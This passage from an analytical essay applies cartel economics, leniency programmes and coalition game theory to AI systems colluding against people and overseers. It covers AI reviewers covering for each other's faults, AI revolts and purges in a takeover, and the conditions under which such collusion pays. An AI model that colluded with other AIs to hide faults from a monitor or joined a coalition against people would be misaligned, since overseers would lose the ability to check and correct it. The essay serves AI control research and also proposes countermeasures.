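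How much an AI stands to lose in a revolt depends on what it already owns. Suppose twenty AIs own 4% of everything each, or 80% in total, and people own the rest. If all twenty revolt and win, each ends up with 5%, and if they lose, each ends up with nothing. Even ignoring the damage from fighting, the revolt benefits them on average only if its chance of success is above 80%. If people instead own 80%, each AI starts with 1%, and the chance only has to be above 20%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Barnett's argument is more convincing once AIs are rich than while people still own most things.

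Barnett's argument is weaker still if AIs own nothing. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks it quite plausible that AIs somewhat more capable than people would not be paid wages, because they don't need them to do the work they were trained for. The proceeds would go to their human owners. Grace's point is that this would limit the AIs' power, but it would also leave them with no property to lose. Anyone who relies on Barnett's argument therefore has a reason to want AIs to own things.

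Barnett's critics made two main replies. One was that AIs would obey the law while they had to, gathering power until they could break it safely. If the AIs together could take over, the critic argued, they could share everything among themselves and would have little reason to trade with people. The other was that people would eventually have almost nothing to trade, and that mining their cities for raw materials would be worth more than their labour. Barnett answered that people could still hold capital or receive income from institutions set up in advance, as pensioners do today, and that AIs that benefit from stable laws might also support enforcing those claims. This answer doesn't settle the dispute, because AIs could agree on laws that protect only each other.

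Thompson (2025) uses a simple model in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* to argue that even a single acquisitive superintelligence would refrain from taking everything under surprisingly weak conditions. He draws on three older ideas in economics. A ruler who expects to collect from a population for years has a reason not to ruin it. A weak producer can take payment in advance from a stronger trader, which leaves the trader little to steal now and a reason to keep the producer safe until the goods are delivered. And rulers whose subjects can leave have to offer them better terms. This last protection disappears if the rulers agree on common terms, so competition among AIs for people can't show that the AIs wouldn't collude. The first two work only if people keep producing something the AI wants, which Barnett's second critic doubts.

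### How much effort would go into a revolt

Grace also questions how much work AIs would put into taking over. She imagines a world in which different AIs trade shares, make films, direct traffic and try to maximise Walmart's profits. They plan and forecast, but they behave like people doing those jobs and have no drive to remake the world for the sake of their work. She thinks such AIs have no more reason to build a private stock of knowledge than a household that could sell its labour instead.

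To estimate the danger, she argues, we need to know what share of the world's thinking AIs do, how much of that comes from goal-directed systems, and how much of the goal-directed thinking serves the AIs' own aims, in particular taking power. If these shares were 10%, 50% and 2%, then 0.1% of the world's thinking would serve AIs' own aims. These figures are only illustrative, and AIs with different aims would have to coordinate to pool even that much. But AIs' share of the world's thinking could grow quickly, and a small fraction of a very large amount of thinking might still be dangerous.

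Grace's comparison with corporations bears more directly on joint action. Corporations can do far more than any individual, and their goals don't match what people in general want. She says the usual argument for AI catastrophe implies that corporations would destroy the world too, and they haven't. Corporations do collude, as the truck makers did, but they do it over prices in a particular market and don't form one bloc against everyone else. The comparison is clearly limited, as Grace anticipates, because corporations are made of people, who can restrain them from inside.

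Her best guess is that AIs will easily be better at coordination than people, and she doesn't base any of this on their being bad at it. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it is overwhelmingly likely.

In another online discussion, a writer claimed that AIs would mostly not want to coordinate because their goals differ. A critic replied that people mostly do want to coordinate because they gain from trade, and that training would reinforce coordination in AIs because it works. He thought an American advertising AI could gain from a deal with a Chinese military AI. The writer agreed that AIs would cooperate wherever it served their separate goals, but he expected many of them to be closer to the status quo than to whichever AI was attempting a takeover, and therefore to resist the attempt.

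If AIs readily make deals that benefit both sides, as that answer implies, Drexler's reviewers might agree to overlook a single fault even if they had no interest in a takeover. The economic argument is about revolts, which are large, dangerous and hard to keep secret, so it is much less reassuring about two AIs that quietly approve each other's work.

### How deployed systems compare

Companies often deploy AI agents as many instances of one model, with memory and channels for reading each other's work. For example, a company might use one model to write software, review it and summarise the reviews for a manager. Even if the company runs hundreds of instances, it might have to count them as a single source under Drexler's rule for copies, and so fall short of the large number he wants.

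When GPT-4 was current, a critic of Drexler's picture of a world with millions of AIs argued that millions of copies are many AIs only in a trivial sense, and that there were only a handful in the sense that matters. But the critic didn't think the copies already acted as a unified entity. Being copies makes it easier for them to agree, but they still need some reason to act against the company.

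A single honest reviewer is enough to ruin a plot if the company sends every objection straight to the manager. If another instance summarises the objections first, that instance can drop one, deliberately or by mistake.

The company can give the writer and the reviewer different instructions. This gives them opposed roles, but they still have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. The company often wants them to share files and messages because that speeds up the work. A reviewer with a record of earlier releases can also learn how the writer usually responds to criticism, so their interactions become repeated and observable, which makes collusion easier. In 2019 Drexler called it natural to use fixed, memory-free systems, but many developers have since added memory because they found it useful.

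Davidad has warned about a more powerful version of this arrangement, in which an AI inside a company analyses patterns across many conversations, keeps long-term memories and can intervene in individual conversations. He thinks this would make coordinated scheming easier, and suggests combining it with privacy protections like those in Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying how people use AI without exposing individual conversations.

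The experiments on mutual approval also used a setting that favours collusion. Cahyono's agents worked in pairs, ran on the same model, exchanged messages and met repeatedly. Drexler would have predicted that such a setting helps collusion, so the high rates of joint rule-breaking don't count against him. The test with a replaced partner poses more of a problem for his view. The remaining agent had no history with its new partner but still accepted unverified work in most of its verdicts. If it did so largely out of habit, breaking up the partnership wouldn't be expected to stop it. Drexler's list is about disrupting plots, but a company whose reviewers approve everything out of habit needs reviewers that check the work.

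An ordinary company can make several of the changes he recommends. It can buy the reviewer from a different developer, send objections directly to a person and start each review with an empty memory. The reviewer will then know less about the project and will probably miss more faults, so the company has to weigh those misses against the collusion it prevents.

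## When incentives make collusion pay

The case for hiding reviewers' verdicts from one another and wiping their memories depends partly on how much the reviewers could gain by covering for each other. Economists who study price-fixing can calculate this gain with a method that works for any agents that meet repeatedly.

### How patient colluders have to be

An agent gets C in each round while collusion holds. If it defects, it gets D in that round and P in every later round, because the others punish it by refusing to collude again. The agent weights a payoff one round away by the discount factor δ, a payoff two rounds away by δ², and so on.

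An agent that keeps colluding gets C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets D + δP/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ),

and multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

For the two reviewers in the original payoff table, D is 4, C is 3 and P is 1. Joint silence can therefore hold if their discount factor is at least 1/3, so they don't need to be very patient.

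Price-fixing takes more patience. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) consider n sellers that offer the same product at the same cost and split the total profit equally. A seller that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for one round, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with no profit. If the total profit is 1, then C is 1/n, D is 1 and P is 0, so the threshold is 1 − 1/n. Each extra seller makes collusion harder, because every member has a smaller share to lose and more of the others' business to steal.

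Now suppose that in each round there is a probability r that somebody exposes the collusion and ends it. Future profits then count for less, and the condition becomes

δ(1 − r) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

*Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) derives the same formula for sellers whose market might disappear.

| Sellers | Discount factor needed | Needed if r is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
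| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | none is high enough |

With a discount factor of 0.9 and no risk of exposure, up to ten sellers can collude. If that risk, r, is 0.2, the left side of the condition falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Three sellers can still collude, since they need 0.67, but four need 0.75 and can't.

Exposure does less to deter the reviewers because their threshold is only 1/3. With the same discount factor, an inspection that only ends their arrangement would have to catch them in more than 63% of rounds to make joint silence unprofitable. A company that inspects less often has to add a penalty. If it catches them 10% of the time, the penalty, charged in the following round, has to be about 16 points, compared with the 3 points silence earns each of them per round.

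Collusion is also harder to sustain when sellers interact less often. If two sellers meet only once every twelve periods, the threshold per period rises from 0.5 to 0.94, because retaliation comes later. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk for this reason. Fewer, larger contracts gave each supplier more to gain by undercutting its rivals and delayed their response.

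When the discount factor reflects only interest, sellers can collude as long as the interest rate per round is below 1/(n − 1), which is 11% for ten sellers. Few businesses pay 11% interest a month, so ten sellers that can change their prices monthly easily meet this condition. AI agents might deal with each other thousands of times a day, which would make interest almost irrelevant. It matters more whether an agent expects to meet the same partner again and whether it cares about later rounds at all. An instance has no later rounds to consider if its operator shuts it down after one review.

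Sellers are also more tempted to defect when the prize is unusually large. In one example from Ivaldi and colleagues, demand is randomly above or below its average by the same proportion. If that proportion is 50%, the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because a seller that cheats in a boom gains more than usual, while the profits it later loses to punishment are only average. Two reviewers that routinely overlook small faults might similarly stop covering for each other when one report would earn an unusually large reward.

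### Twenty reviewers and one decision

Agents that meet only once can't threaten each other with future punishment. If 20 reviewers have all found the same fault and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

If one of them reports, it gets a sure reward of 1. If it stays silent, it gets S when nobody else reports and nothing when anybody does. The other 19 all stay silent about 13.5% of the time, so silence is worth 0.135 × S on average, which is more than the reward for reporting only if S is above about 7.4. With one other system instead of 19, S would only have to be above 1.1.

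The 10% may not hold if the reviewers do this calculation themselves. If S is 5, each of them does better to report, and the chance of a report rises to 100%. If S is 10, each does better to stay silent, and the chance falls to zero. Universal silence and universal reporting are both equilibria whenever S is above 1, because a reviewer certain of its colleagues' silence prefers S to 1, and one certain that somebody else will report prefers 1 to nothing. The figure of 7.4 is therefore how large S must be before a reviewer with modest doubts about the others will stay silent too.

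The result changes a lot if the reviewers' choices are linked. Suppose the 20 are five copies each of four models, and copies of the same model always choose alike. The probability that all 20 stay silent is then 0.9⁴, or 66%. If a reviewer can count on its own copies to choose as it does, its only risk is the other three models, and S has to be above just 1.4. If all 20 are copies of one model, any S above 1 is enough. It is disputed whether a copy may treat its own choice as a guide to what the other copies will choose.

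### Many equilibria

When the discount factor is above the threshold, collusion is possible, but it isn't the only rational outcome. Under the folk theorem in game theory, sufficiently patient players who interact indefinitely can sustain any level of profit between zero and the joint maximum. Two sellers patient enough to sustain the monopoly price could also charge slightly more than cost, or compete forever. Two patient reviewers could rationally hide every fault, report every fault, or hide only the faults in even-numbered releases.

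The threshold therefore separates situations where collusion can hold from those where it can't, but it doesn't give the probability that collusion will occur. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that theory is little help in predicting whether a particular industry will settle on a collusive equilibrium, or which one. Anyone who predicts that AIs will collude because they could gain from it also needs a reason to expect that equilibrium. Kokotajlo tries to supply one by suggesting that "all the AIs against the humans" is a focal point.

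In standard theory, two sellers can collude at any discount factor above the threshold, at 0.6 as well as at 0.95. In practice, how far the discount factor is above the threshold does seem to matter. The economist Lisa Bruttel ran laboratory markets with two sellers and found that collusion was less likely when the threshold was higher. The threshold is therefore a rough guide to how hard it is to collude, but it doesn't give the probability that a company will do so.

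### When nobody can see who defected

All these calculations assume that every agent notices a defection at once. In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that cartels fail because this assumption doesn't hold. Members agree to keep prices high and then secretly offer customers discounts. When the others discover the cheating, a price war follows. The members may try again later, but the same temptation to cheat will end that agreement too.

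Edward Green and Robert Porter accepted in 1984 that secret cheating was the main threat to a cartel, but argued that price wars might be how a cartel survives. Members can't tell whether their sales fell because a rival cheated or because customers bought less, so they respond to any sharp fall with a temporary price war. Members refrain from cheating to avoid starting one.

Ivaldi and colleagues work through a simple model from a textbook by Jean Tirole, a co-author of their report. Each of two sellers sees only its own sales, and in some periods there are no customers. If the sellers never punished a period without sales, each would undercut the other and blame bad luck, but punishing it forever would end their collusion the first time customers failed to appear. They do best with a price war just long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

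Suppose there are no customers in 20% of periods and the discount factor is 0.9. In their formula, a two-period price war is then enough to deter cheating. The sellers spend about two periods in every seven in a price war even though neither ever cheats, and they earn roughly a quarter less than they could if they saw each other's prices. If there are no customers in half of all periods or more, no price war is long enough to deter cheating, and collusion breaks down.

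So a company that sees its reviewers report each other for a while can't conclude that they have stopped colluding. The model suggests that the company can discourage collusion by sometimes holding back a release for its own reasons without explaining why. A reviewer then can't tell whether its colleague broke their tacit agreement, so the two have to punish each other more often, and beyond a certain point the agreement isn't worth keeping.

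### Cartels and laboratory markets

Cartels often last much longer than Stigler's argument suggests. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies covering nearly two centuries and found average lifespans of 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others lasted five to ten years or even decades. Cheating seldom broke them up. New competitors and disputes over how to adjust the agreement did so more often.

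In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow found that 81 international cartels convicted by American or European authorities since 1990 had lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. The cartels had an average of 7.4 members, and one shipping cartel had 35. Only six ended mainly because of cheating. About a third had a scheme for compensating members whose sales differed from the agreed amounts, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. The threat of punishment may deter cheating, but having to carry it out is usually a sign that the cartel is failing.

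These firms kept illegal price-fixing agreements for years, though no court would enforce them, because they wanted the future profits. This supports the view that capable AIs could rely on each other's promises without any outside authority. But a cartel member expects to keep making sales, whereas an AI cheated by its partners after a takeover may never get a chance to punish them.

The cartel figures don't measure how often firms collude when they have the chance, because researchers mostly study cartels that were caught and have no records of rivals that considered an agreement and decided against it. Very short cartels are also easy to miss. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* covers all 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished up to 2022. They lasted four years on average, but about a fifth lasted less than three months.

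Laboratory markets avoid this selection problem because researchers can count the groups that never collude. In many of them, each participant plays a seller and decides how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, so sellers collude by producing less. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) compared markets with two to five sellers and found more collusion with two than with four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later experiments that found a similar effect of the number of sellers.

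More time doesn't seem to help larger groups collude much. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let participants play for 1,200 periods. The markets with two sellers gradually became collusive, but none of those with four did so permanently. Average output in the four-seller markets even stayed above the Nash equilibrium for a single round, which means the sellers competed more fiercely than that equilibrium predicts.

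Communication changes how the number of sellers affects collusion. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that sellers in groups of every size made higher profits when they could talk, and that medium-sized groups gained most. In *Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence*, sellers in groups of two, four or six could exchange written messages. Although their promises weren't binding, the number of sellers no longer had a significant effect on the outcome.

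This helps to explain why cartels with seven members can last for years when four strangers in a laboratory can't collude for long. Cartel members talk to each other, and many of the larger cartels use a trade association to organise them. So two of the conditions on Drexler's list, having many AIs and limiting their communication, are not separate safeguards. A company that goes from the original two reviewers to twenty but gives them all a shared chat channel may gain much less than it expects. The evidence from cartels and laboratories comes from people, though, and AI agents may find it easier or harder to reach an understanding.

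### Bribing the supervisor

Sellers in a cartel all have the same role, but a reviewer has power over the AI whose work it checks. Tirole studied this kind of arrangement in a 1986 article on collusion in organisations. An owner hires a worker to do a job and a supervisor to watch the worker. The supervisor either finds proof that the job was easier than the worker claimed or finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but can't invent it. If the proof would cost the worker money, the worker can offer the supervisor part of that money to report finding nothing, and the owner can't tell this report from an honest one.

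Suppose the worker saves 10 if the supervisor hides the proof. Secret payments are awkward, so a bribe that costs the worker 10 is worth only 6 to the supervisor. The owner can prevent the bribe by paying the supervisor slightly more than 6 for proof. The owner can also reduce what the worker stands to lose, which leaves less money for a bribe. Both remedies cost the owner something, so a supervisor is worth less to the owner than if nobody could bribe it.

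An AI that writes software may have no money to offer its reviewer, but it can return a favour if the two later swap roles. The agents in the *PROVE* experiment could have done this because they judged each other's work. A company can prevent this by making sure that no AI reviews its own reviewer. The reward for proof in Tirole's model is harder to copy because it relies on the supervisor being unable to forge evidence. A reviewer that could plant a fault and then report it would earn an undeserved reward.

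### Leniency for AI agents

Leniency programmes apply the same idea among equals by increasing what a cartel member gains by exposing the others. In 1993 the US Department of Justice made immunity automatic for the first member to confess before an investigation begins. Applications rose from about one a year to two a month, according to an official's figures cited by Levenstein and Suslow.

Members still choose which cartels to report, and some confessions made under leniency evidently come from members of cartels that are no longer profitable. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already under indictment over a vitamins cartel, told the authorities about a second cartel in methionine, a feed additive, but kept quiet about a third. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because a large producer refused to join, while the third cartel controlled its whole market.

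A programme that offers only partial leniency can even help a cartel. If a member that confesses still has to pay part of the fine, or compensation to customers, it has an extra reason not to leave. In the reviewers' game, a half-point penalty for confessing would lower D from 4 to 3.5, which would lower the discount factor needed for joint silence from 0.33 to 0.2.

Rewards work in the other direction, but they have to be large if the agents expect to meet many more times. Raising the payoff for a lone report from 4 to 7 increases the threshold only to 0.67. If both reviewers have a discount factor of 0.9, a lone report has to pay more than 21, or seven times what silence earns in a round. In their survey of anti-collusion methods, Idowu and colleagues warn that agents with long horizons may value future collusion more than immunity today, and that agents could take turns colluding and reporting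 each other to collect the rewards. The reviewers would have a reason to take turns once a lone report paid more than 6, since they would then earn more than 3 a round on average. This would be harmful if they created faults in order to report them, but not if they reported real ones.

One proposed scheme avoids paying rewards. The operator promises that if one pricing agent cuts its price first and the others retaliate, it will top up that agent's revenue. Since every agent knows it can cut its price safely, they should all return to competitive prices immediately, and the operator should never have to pay. The scheme depends on the operator recognising retaliation, which is easier with prices than with reviews.

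Other parts of a leniency programme would work less well with AI agents. A human informant can hand over emails and minutes that investigators can check, but an AI agent may offer only a summary or a probability estimate. Agents might also file false reports against rivals. And an agent that learned to collude in training may have no internal representation of what it is doing to report. Idowu and colleagues therefore suggest adding separate agents that only look for collusion and don't compete with the others. This removes one motive for joining the collusion, though these agents could still share the others' blind spots.

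Fines and bans have a different weakness because they need somebody to punish. MAN was still the same company after the truck cartel ended, but a developer can copy, reset or alter an AI agent at almost no cost. If a marketplace bans a model for colluding, the developer might change 1% of its parameters and enter it as a new one. There is no agreed test for when an altered agent counts as a different agent. A marketplace could penalise the developer instead, since a developer can't change its identity so easily. However, Idowu and colleagues worry that this would punish organisations for behaviour they never programmed.

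Easy copying also makes it harder for agents to punish each other. If a reviewer breaks an understanding and comes back under a new identity, its former partner can't retaliate. Idowu and colleagues propose exploiting this by giving agents temporary pseudonyms and regularly shuffling the groups they work in. Shuffling makes two agents less likely to meet again, which has the same effect in the formula as a higher r.

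Changes to the setting seem to carry over best, because they don't require anyone to identify a culprit. Sealed bids, for example, let a cartel member undercut the others before they can respond. An operator can do the same for reviewers by collecting all their verdicts before showing any of them. New entrants can also upset an existing understanding. France's three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012, and then all three launched low-cost brands. An operator could regularly add reviewers that come from other developers and haven't learned the existing group's habits.

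These changes can interfere with each other. An agent that can't send messages can't easily confess, so an operator that cuts communication between reviewers needs to leave each of them a separate way to reach a person. Replacing or renaming agents often makes them lose track of who defected, but the operator has to keep its own record of which is which so that it can still reward the right one.

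## Which coalitions form when goals differ

With two reviewers, it is obvious who would collude with whom. When people and several AIs can all make deals, each party also has to choose its partners, and anyone who expects the AIs to unite against people is predicting that the AIs will choose each other.

### Three parties and one prize

The parties are people (H) and two AIs with different goals (A and B). The value of a coalition is the total its members can secure for themselves, whatever everyone else does. A division of the gains is in the core if no group of the parties could do better by acting on its own.

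Suppose any two of the three parties can take a prize of 1, while one party alone gets nothing. A and B agree to split the prize equally. H would then get nothing, so it offers A 0.6 to switch sides. B responds by offering H 0.5, which beats the 0.4 H would have kept, and A then has to make an offer of its own. Such offers are ruled out only if every pair already holds at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts each party twice, so the three would need at least 1.5 in total, but they have only 1. The core is therefore empty.

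Some pair will probably win anyway, but the incentives don't determine which one. Speed might. If AIs negotiate much faster than people, as Ruthenis expects, A and B could take the prize before H makes an offer.

Now suppose H is too weak to help anyone win, so only A and B together can take the prize. Any way of sharing it between them is in the core, and H gets nothing. *The Core*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, has a similar example in which four parties divide $100 million. If a division needs an 80% majority, two of the parties are veto players, meaning that they belong to every winning coalition, and any split of the whole sum between those two is stable.

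The result reverses if H has the veto instead, for example because H controls the electricity supply and needs only one AI as a partner. The core then gives H everything, because if A were getting 0.1, H and B could drop A and share that 0.1. This probably exaggerates how well H would do, since A and B could agree to refuse any offer below a quarter each, which would itself be collusion.

Peace among all three parties may also be worth more than what a pair can take. Suppose all three together produce 1.6, while any pair can still take 1. A division is stable only if every pair gets at least 1, so no party can get more than 0.6. The two parties other than H then get at most 1.2 between them, which leaves H at least 0.4. H therefore gets between 0.4 and 0.6 in every stable division.

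H is guaranteed that share only because it can help either AI win. If A and B together can take 1 without H, but neither AI can win with just H's help, a stable division can give H anything from 0 to 0.6.

| Who can take a prize of 1 | What all three produce together | H's share in the core |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair | 1 | No stable division |
| Only A and B | 1 | 0 |
| H with either AI | 1 | 1 |
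| Any pair | 1.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Only A and B | 1.6 | 0 to 0.6 |

People who want a share therefore need to be able to decide which side wins a conflict between AIs, or at least to make peace worth more to the AIs than what they could take by force. Barnett's critics expect people to lose both advantages eventually, as their help in a fight and their work both become worthless.

These calculations treat every agreement as final. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theory paper on whether everyone joins one alliance, states that once a coalition has signed, it acts as a single rational player with "no internal politics" and never reopens the division of the gains. Letting members renegotiate would probably change the paper's results on whether such an alliance forms. Anyone who writes about "the AIs" as one player makes the same assumption, often without noticing.

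### Are two AIs playing a zero-sum game?

In Yudkowsky's 2022 exchange with Drexler, participants also argued at length over whether two AIs with unrelated goals could gain by allying. A critic of Yudkowsky argued that two AIs that both want to remake the universe are in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The participant who had proposed the coin flip denied this.

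AIs with exactly opposed goals gain nothing from the coin flip. But an AI whose goals are unrelated to its rival's would prefer even a 1% chance of controlling the universe, with the rival controlling it otherwise, to being switched off for certain.

The critic fell back on his point that either an AI or people will eventually control everything, so that the payoffs of all three always add up to 1.

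When three players compete for a fixed total, two of them can still gain by allying against the third. Suppose the players are two AI systems, A and B, and a human, H, and any pair can take the whole prize. A and B have a reason to ally because each can go from nothing to an even chance of the prize at H's expense. But H and A have the same reason to ally against B. The core of this game is empty, meaning that however the prize is divided, some pair could do better by allying.

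Their underlying disagreement was about whether H can be a partner, which the payoffs don't determine. Yudkowsky thought people couldn't read AIs well enough to join their agreements, which would leave A and B as the only possible alliance. The critic expected AIs to be similar enough to human brains that people would be no different from AIs as partners.

The critic's description fits better after people have lost. If A and B must then fight until one of them has everything, anything that raises A's chance of winning lowers B's by the same amount, and their alliance ends. His opponent pointed out that A and B could still both lose by fighting, since a war would waste resources and might destroy them both. The critic thought the waste would be tiny compared with the universe and mutual destruction very unlikely.

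His opponent also noted that an AI might care less about the second half of the universe than about the first. If it values a share by the square root of its size, half for certain is worth 0.71 and a coin flip for everything is worth 0.5. Two such AIs would rather divide the universe than fight over it. The critic's claim therefore depends on what the AIs want, not just on whether their goals are unrelated.

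The critic also thought it unrealistic that none of twenty AIs would be even partly aligned with people. He expected the partly aligned ones to ally with each other, as the democracies did in the Second World War, and the rest to form an alliance of convenience that would keep splitting after any victory. Another participant objected that the Soviet Union had done most to win the war in Europe, so the winning allies hardly shared values. The example seems to show that allies with very different values can stay together long enough to win, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

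### As few partners as possible

In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that members of a winning alliance have a reason to keep it small, because every extra member takes a share of the spoils. He concluded, as quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, that in zero-sum games with rational, perfectly informed players who can pay each other, only minimum winning coalitions form, which would lose if any member left. In similar real situations, he wrote, people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger".

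Suppose twenty AIs have one unit of power each and people together have five. A coalition needs more than half of the 25 units to win. All twenty AIs together would win easily and get 5% of the prize each, but thirteen could also win and would get 7.7% each. Riker's principle therefore predicts that seven AIs would be left out along with people, whereas in Yudkowsky's equilibrium all twenty AIs cooperate and leave out only people.

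People might even be the more attractive partners. Together with eight AIs they also have thirteen units, and if they settled for a fifth of the prize, each of those AIs would get 10%. But people who have a lot to lose and don't trust AIs might well ask for more than a fifth.

Riker's principle says that in zero-sum games, participants form coalitions only as large as they believe they need to win. An AI that isn't sure how strong its rivals are will therefore want some spare allies in case it has misjudged. Including a party may also take fewer resources than fighting it, in which case the game is no longer zero-sum. The principle is a useful warning against assuming that a coalition includes everyone who could join it, but it doesn't cover what the winners do to each other afterwards.

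### Who would be removed next

Kokotajlo asked whether an alliance of AIs and people would next remove an AI or the people. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this kind of question in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). They had in mind regimes where nothing stops a ruling group from purging its own members.

In this model, each party has a fixed amount of power. A group can remove everybody else if it holds more than a set share of the remaining parties' total power, such as half. The survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise not to purge an ally later, and everybody considers what will happen later when deciding what to do. A coalition is self-enforcing if it will not purge any of its own members after it wins.

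If A has a power of 5, B 4 and H 3, any two of them have more than half of the total of 12 and can remove the third.

- If A and B remove H, A has 5 of the remaining 9 and can remove B.
- If A and H remove B, A has 5 of the remaining 8 and can remove H.
- If B and H remove A, B has 4 of the remaining 7 and can remove H.

The weaker member of each pair refuses to join because it would be removed next. All three survive, and H keeps a quarter of the prize. B spares H out of self-interest, since H's power stops A from having a majority on its own. If H's power fell below 1, A could remove both of the others without help.

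H can also survive by joining an alliance against a very strong AI. If a third AI, C, has a power of 10, then A, B and H together have 12 of the total 22. They can remove C, and they already know that they are safe with each other. Any alliance that includes C and removes somebody leaves C with more than half of the remaining power, so the others have good reason to avoid it.

The model also implies that an alliance of twenty AIs with slightly unequal power is not self-enforcing. A group of two is not self-enforcing, but a group of three is. Any group of four, five or six contains three that can remove the rest, so the next self-enforcing size is seven, and after that fifteen. Fifteen of the twenty can therefore remove the other five, and an AI that expected to be one of those five would have a reason to oppose the alliance from the start. This is a problem for the prediction that all twenty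 would cooperate, though fifteen AIs might be enough to get rid of people.

H's safety depends heavily on how evenly matched A and B are and on how much power an attack needs. If A and B both have a power of 4, neither can remove the other once H is gone, so they can safely remove H and each get half of the prize instead of 36%. The same happens with the original powers of 5, 4 and 3 if an attack succeeds only with more than 60% of the power. A and B have 75% between them, but A has only 56% once H is gone, so B no longer has to fear A. People are therefore worse off when the AIs are evenly matched, or when defence is so easy that the AIs needn't fear each other.

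In the model, each party's power is fixed, but Kokotajlo expects AIs to gain power quickly relative to people. If A and B both double their power twice while H's stays the same, A will have 20 of the 39 units of power and can remove both others. To prevent this, B would need to foresee it and act while H could still help.

The result also assumes that the AIs can't make binding commitments. If A could prove that it would never turn on B, B could safely join it in removing H. The "who is next?" argument protects people only to the extent that AIs can't trust one another, which is why Yudkowsky's claim that they could inspect each other's code matters.

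### Why AIs might fail to reach a deal

A joint gain doesn't guarantee a bargain. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, asks why AIs and people might fight even though fighting destroys things that both want. He uses a model from political science in which two sides divide a pot of 1. A wins a war with probability p, and the war destroys a proportion d of the pot. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d), so both prefer peace if A's share x satisfies

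p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, both prefer peace when A gets between 40% and 60%. The width of this range always equals the share that war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The range of deals both sides would accept can vanish if they disagree about who would win. If A thinks it has a 70% chance and B thinks its own chance is 60%, A wants at least 0.56 of the pot and B wants at least 0.48, which adds up to more than the whole. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between AIs and people. AIs' abilities are hard to measure, there has never been such a war to learn from, the two sides may analyse evidence differently, and each has a reason to bluff.

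Two AIs also have no past wars to learn from and the same reason to bluff. But they might measure each other's abilities better than people can, and AIs with similar training may interpret the same evidence in the same way. Private information may therefore be a weaker obstacle between two AIs than between AIs and people, unless the AIs deliberately hide what they can do.

Shifts in power are a harder problem, because they can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything. Suppose A and B share an income of 1 a year for four years. A war gives the winner all the income from then on, minus the 20% that the fighting destroys. Today the odds are even, so B expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6 from fighting at once. By the second year, A will be strong enough to win 90% of the time. B could then expect only 0.1 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.24 from fighting, so A would have no reason to give it more than that over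 the remaining three years. Even if A gives B all of the first year's income, B ends up with only 1.24, which is less than the 1.6 it expects from attacking now.

A would promise B half of each year's income, which would give B 2, but A would have no reason to keep this promise once it is stronger. Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often bargain their way through gradual shifts in power, which makes sudden jumps in ability more dangerous. He expects AIs to improve in such jumps. Rival AIs from different developers could overtake each other this way, so the problem may be as bad between AIs as between AIs and people.

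Some bargains themselves shift power between the parties. Goldstein's examples are an agreement that lets AIs improve themselves and one that lets people switch AIs off. Two AIs that divided the world's computing power would face a similar difficulty, since whichever got more could use it to become stronger and then demand a new division.

Goldstein also argues that people and AIs may lack focal points for limiting a war. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back against an unlimited attack gets nothing, while the attacker gets 0.3. A side therefore benefits from holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human armies can spare each other's cities and civilians, but AIs may have neither. Two AIs could more easily find a symmetrical rule, such as leaving each other's data centres alone.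 This supports Kokotajlo's view that AIs would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people.

All these promises would be easier to keep if someone enforced them. Goldstein describes how AIs might build their own government, starting with strikes and shared research projects and later adding mutual protection, police and taxes. The AIs could punish rule-breakers with cyberattacks. Such a government would make an alliance against people much easier to sustain. But AIs would need to cooperate quite a lot to create it, so it can't explain how they first come to trust each other. One of Goldstein's remedies is to let AIs take part in democratic institutions, which could also enforce deals between AIs and people.

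Goldstein intends his analysis to cover a single powerful AI, a swarm of identical AIs and a union of different ones, and he thinks the structure of the conflict matters more than the structure of the AI side. But the analysis omits that different AIs, before they can bargain or fight as one party, have to solve among themselves the same problems that he thinks could lead to war with people.

### Language models in a game with room for alliances

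Some experiments put language models in situations where they would benefit from an alliance. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource.

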